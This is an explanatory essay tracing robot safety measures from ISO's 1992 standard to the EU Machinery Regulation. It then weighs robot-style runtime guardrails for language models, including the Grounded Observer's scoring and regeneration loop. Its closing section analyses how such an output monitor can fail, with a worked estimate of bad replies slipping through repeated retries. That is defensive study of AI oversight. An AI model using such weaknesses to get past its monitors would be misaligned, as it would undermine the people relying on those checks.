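ISO's *Manipulating industrial robots*, numbered 10218 with no part number, dates from 1992, and ISO withdrew it only in May 2006. Hartmann and colleagues start this history in 2006, which is correct for the document numbered 10218-1 but leaves out the 1992 text and so hides how much changed later. (Saito and colleagues date the earlier document to 1993, but its cover is dated January 1992.) The 1992 text had two basic principles. The first was that nobody should be present during automatic operation, and the second was to remove or reduce hazards for anyone who had to enter the robot's safeguarded area, for example with a speed limit of 250 mm per second. The text also let the robot's controller restrict the arm's range if this was as safe as mechanical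 stops, so a limit set partly in software was already acceptable.

The 2011 edition covered collaborative robotics, though Hartmann and colleagues wrongly write that it "did not address" the subject. Saito and colleagues list its measures for collaborative operation, which include monitored stops, hand guiding, separation distances and limits on power or force. Slides from Japan's labour ministry attribute several of the same measures to the 2011 edition. But the edition lacked detail, so designers had to work out speed limits and response times from their own risk assessments until ISO published its tables of force and pressure limits in 2016.

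By then Universal Robots had been selling lightweight robot arms for eight years. A robot maker told Sanneman and colleagues that buyers were confused when companies began to market arms as "safe", because the job the arm did also had to be safe. In 2020, many companies were still unsure how to define safety for robots without cages.

### What Europe will ask of safety functions that learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and changes to the EU AI law's timetable haven't delayed it, according to Le Fil Robotique. It replaces a directive from 2006. Unlike an ISO standard, it binds anyone who sells machinery in the EU.

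The regulation has special requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that can change through machine learning. If self-evolving software performs a safety function, such as stopping the arm when it detects a person, the manufacturer must have an independent body assess it. The risk assessment has to cover foreseeable changes in behaviour after the sale. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The system must also record data on its safety decisions and keep the data for a year.

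It is less clear how this applies to a neural network that is trained before sale and then stays fixed. "Self-evolving" could cover only software that keeps learning in use, which would exclude many of the systems that detect people today.

The lawmakers mostly cited new technology. The preamble describes machines that learn new actions and become more autonomous, and refers to a 2020 European Commission report that found gaps in the existing safety law. The requirement to stay within a defined space is close to what a safety filter does, but the regulation does not specify a method, so a mechanical stop or a fence could satisfy part of the requirement.

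### Which explanation fits which protection

Accidents best explain why fences became complete and why there are rules for work inside them. Urada's death led to Japan's rules, Japanese engineers based a national standard on those rules, and ISO's 1992 edition drew on that standard. The two American plants that NIOSH investigated also closed the gaps in their barriers only after someone had died. All three sites already had a barrier, so accidents made fences complete or compulsory but had little to do with their invention. The Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association (2018) says that accidents have declined as the rules and standards spread, though Japan still had about 30 a year.

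Cost and flexibility explain collaborative robots much better than accidents, which can't explain why companies wanted to remove fences. The Japanese relaxation shows this. Factories in the 1980s were already short of floor space and had jobs that needed both a person and a machine, but companies had to wait for light arms with force sensors in their joints and controllers reliable enough to monitor the robot's speed.

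Safety filters and shields were developed mostly for robots that can't be fully tested in advance because they keep learning or take any spoken instruction. A filter checks each command as it comes, whereas a programmer can check a whole welding program before anyone relies on it, by running it slowly and watching every movement.

However, even before learning robots, engineers built systems that they couldn't check in every case beforehand. The first shields were for computer chips, and the Simplex architecture protected factories from bugs in ordinary software. Cost was also a reason for using Simplex, since shutdowns were expensive.

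### Protections that came early and protections that stayed

The usual account is weakest on the order of events. Goertz's group was operating mechanical arms from behind a shielding wall more than ten years before the first Unimate started work. The table lists the invention of each protection, its use and the rules about it separately.

| Protection | Early example | Common use | Rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
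| Fence with an interlock | Guards on older machines | Robot cells of the 1980s, often with gaps | Japanese law in 1983; voluntary US standard in 1986 |
| Remote operation | Argonne, late 1940s | Nuclear laboratories, later robotaxis | German law on driverless cars in 2021 |
| Collision detection | One US robot maker, by 1986 | Light arms sold since 2008 | Voluntary ISO force limits in 2016 |
| Safety filter | Simplex, 1995 | Mostly research robots | No general requirement |

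Software that steers a robot away from obstacles is also older than the stages suggest. In 1986 Oussama Khatib, a roboticist at Stanford University, published a method in which the goal pulls the arm towards it and obstacles push the arm away. These are imaginary forces that the controller turns into real movements. The push from an obstacle is

F = η(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀) ÷ ρ²

where ρ is the distance to the obstacle, ρ₀ is the distance at which the push begins and η sets its strength. If ρ₀ is half a metre, the push at 10 cm is 25 times as strong as at 25 cm. Khatib used a camera to make an industrial arm avoid moving obstacles. The method is not a safety filter in the later sense, because it doesn't check whether the motors can stop the arm in time. But Khatib was working on the problem in the same year that the first American robot standard appeared.

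Later protections did not replace earlier ones. Agility's humanoids still work behind barriers, and Feng and colleagues describe their three stages as adding to one another. They assign ISO 10218 to the stage that deals with faulty components, but since 2006 that standard has also covered robots that work with people, which belongs to their next stage.

Engineers and lawmakers knew early on that fences and stop buttons had limits, but they often waited to act until someone died, a company saw a cheaper way to work, or the technology was good enough.

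### Should language models copy robots?

In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) use the history of robot safety to argue that language models should have protections like a robot's safety filter. Developers now train a model to prefer good answers, give it written instructions, or screen its answers with other software. These guardrails make bad answers rarer but seldom rule any out. Ramnauth and colleagues argue that roboticists were in the same position decades ago and responded by controlling machines while they ran.

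One approach treats a conversation as something that changes over time, like the position of a robot arm. Each of a tutor's replies may be acceptable while the lesson gradually becomes discouraging. The guardrail should therefore allow only replies that keep the conversation in a safe set, whatever the user does next.

In the Grounded Observer, one model proposes a reply and separate software scores it against written rules. One rule might require an empathy score of at least 0.50 when the user seems frustrated. The observer rejects a reply that scores 0.21 and has the model generate another. A reply that scores 0.47 passes if the rule has a tolerance of 0.05, because it falls short by only 0.03. Developers can change the rules without retraining the model.

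Ramnauth and colleagues have used the system for small talk, for therapy with autistic adults at home, and for calming pupils in schools. In the small-talk tests, models told to chat casually kept drifting back to giving information and help. An observer that checked length, tone and topic kept them to small talk better than instructions alone did. This is useful evidence that checking during a conversation can work, though in a case where failure does little harm.

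The paper acknowledges that the framework gives no absolute guarantee, because software can only estimate the state of a conversation and social norms are hard to turn into rules. This is a serious limitation, since proof is much of what the framework is meant to borrow from robotics. A robot's filter can calculate braking distance from speed and deceleration, but an empathy score isn't a distance in that sense, and nobody knows how many replies it takes to stop an argument. The robot's filter can also assume that a person walks at no more than 1.6 m/s, while there is no similar limit on what someone may type next.

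Each time the observer rejects a reply and asks for a new one, a bad reply has another chance to get through. Suppose the model keeps producing bad replies and the observer wrongly passes 5% of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that one gets through within ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A prepared fallback reply would avoid this, and Ramnauth and colleagues recommend one for stronger guarantees. But silence or a stock phrase may be the wrong response to someone who is thinking about suicide, whereas a fixed robot arm can usually stop safely.

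Decades ago, factories protected people mainly by keeping them away from robots, as ISO's 1992 standard required. Software filters with mathematical proofs of safety came later, and they work best on distances and speeds. When a robot has to recognise that a cup holds boiling water, its designers rely on learned models and tests, much as chatbot designers do.

The comparison is stronger for language models that use software tools, because a program can check a definite action, such as making a payment or deleting a file, before it happens. Ramnauth and colleagues describe systems that do this, and note that someone has to write precise rules for them. The equivalent of a fence is to withhold access to a tool. A model with no access to a payment system can't make a payment, whatever it writes.
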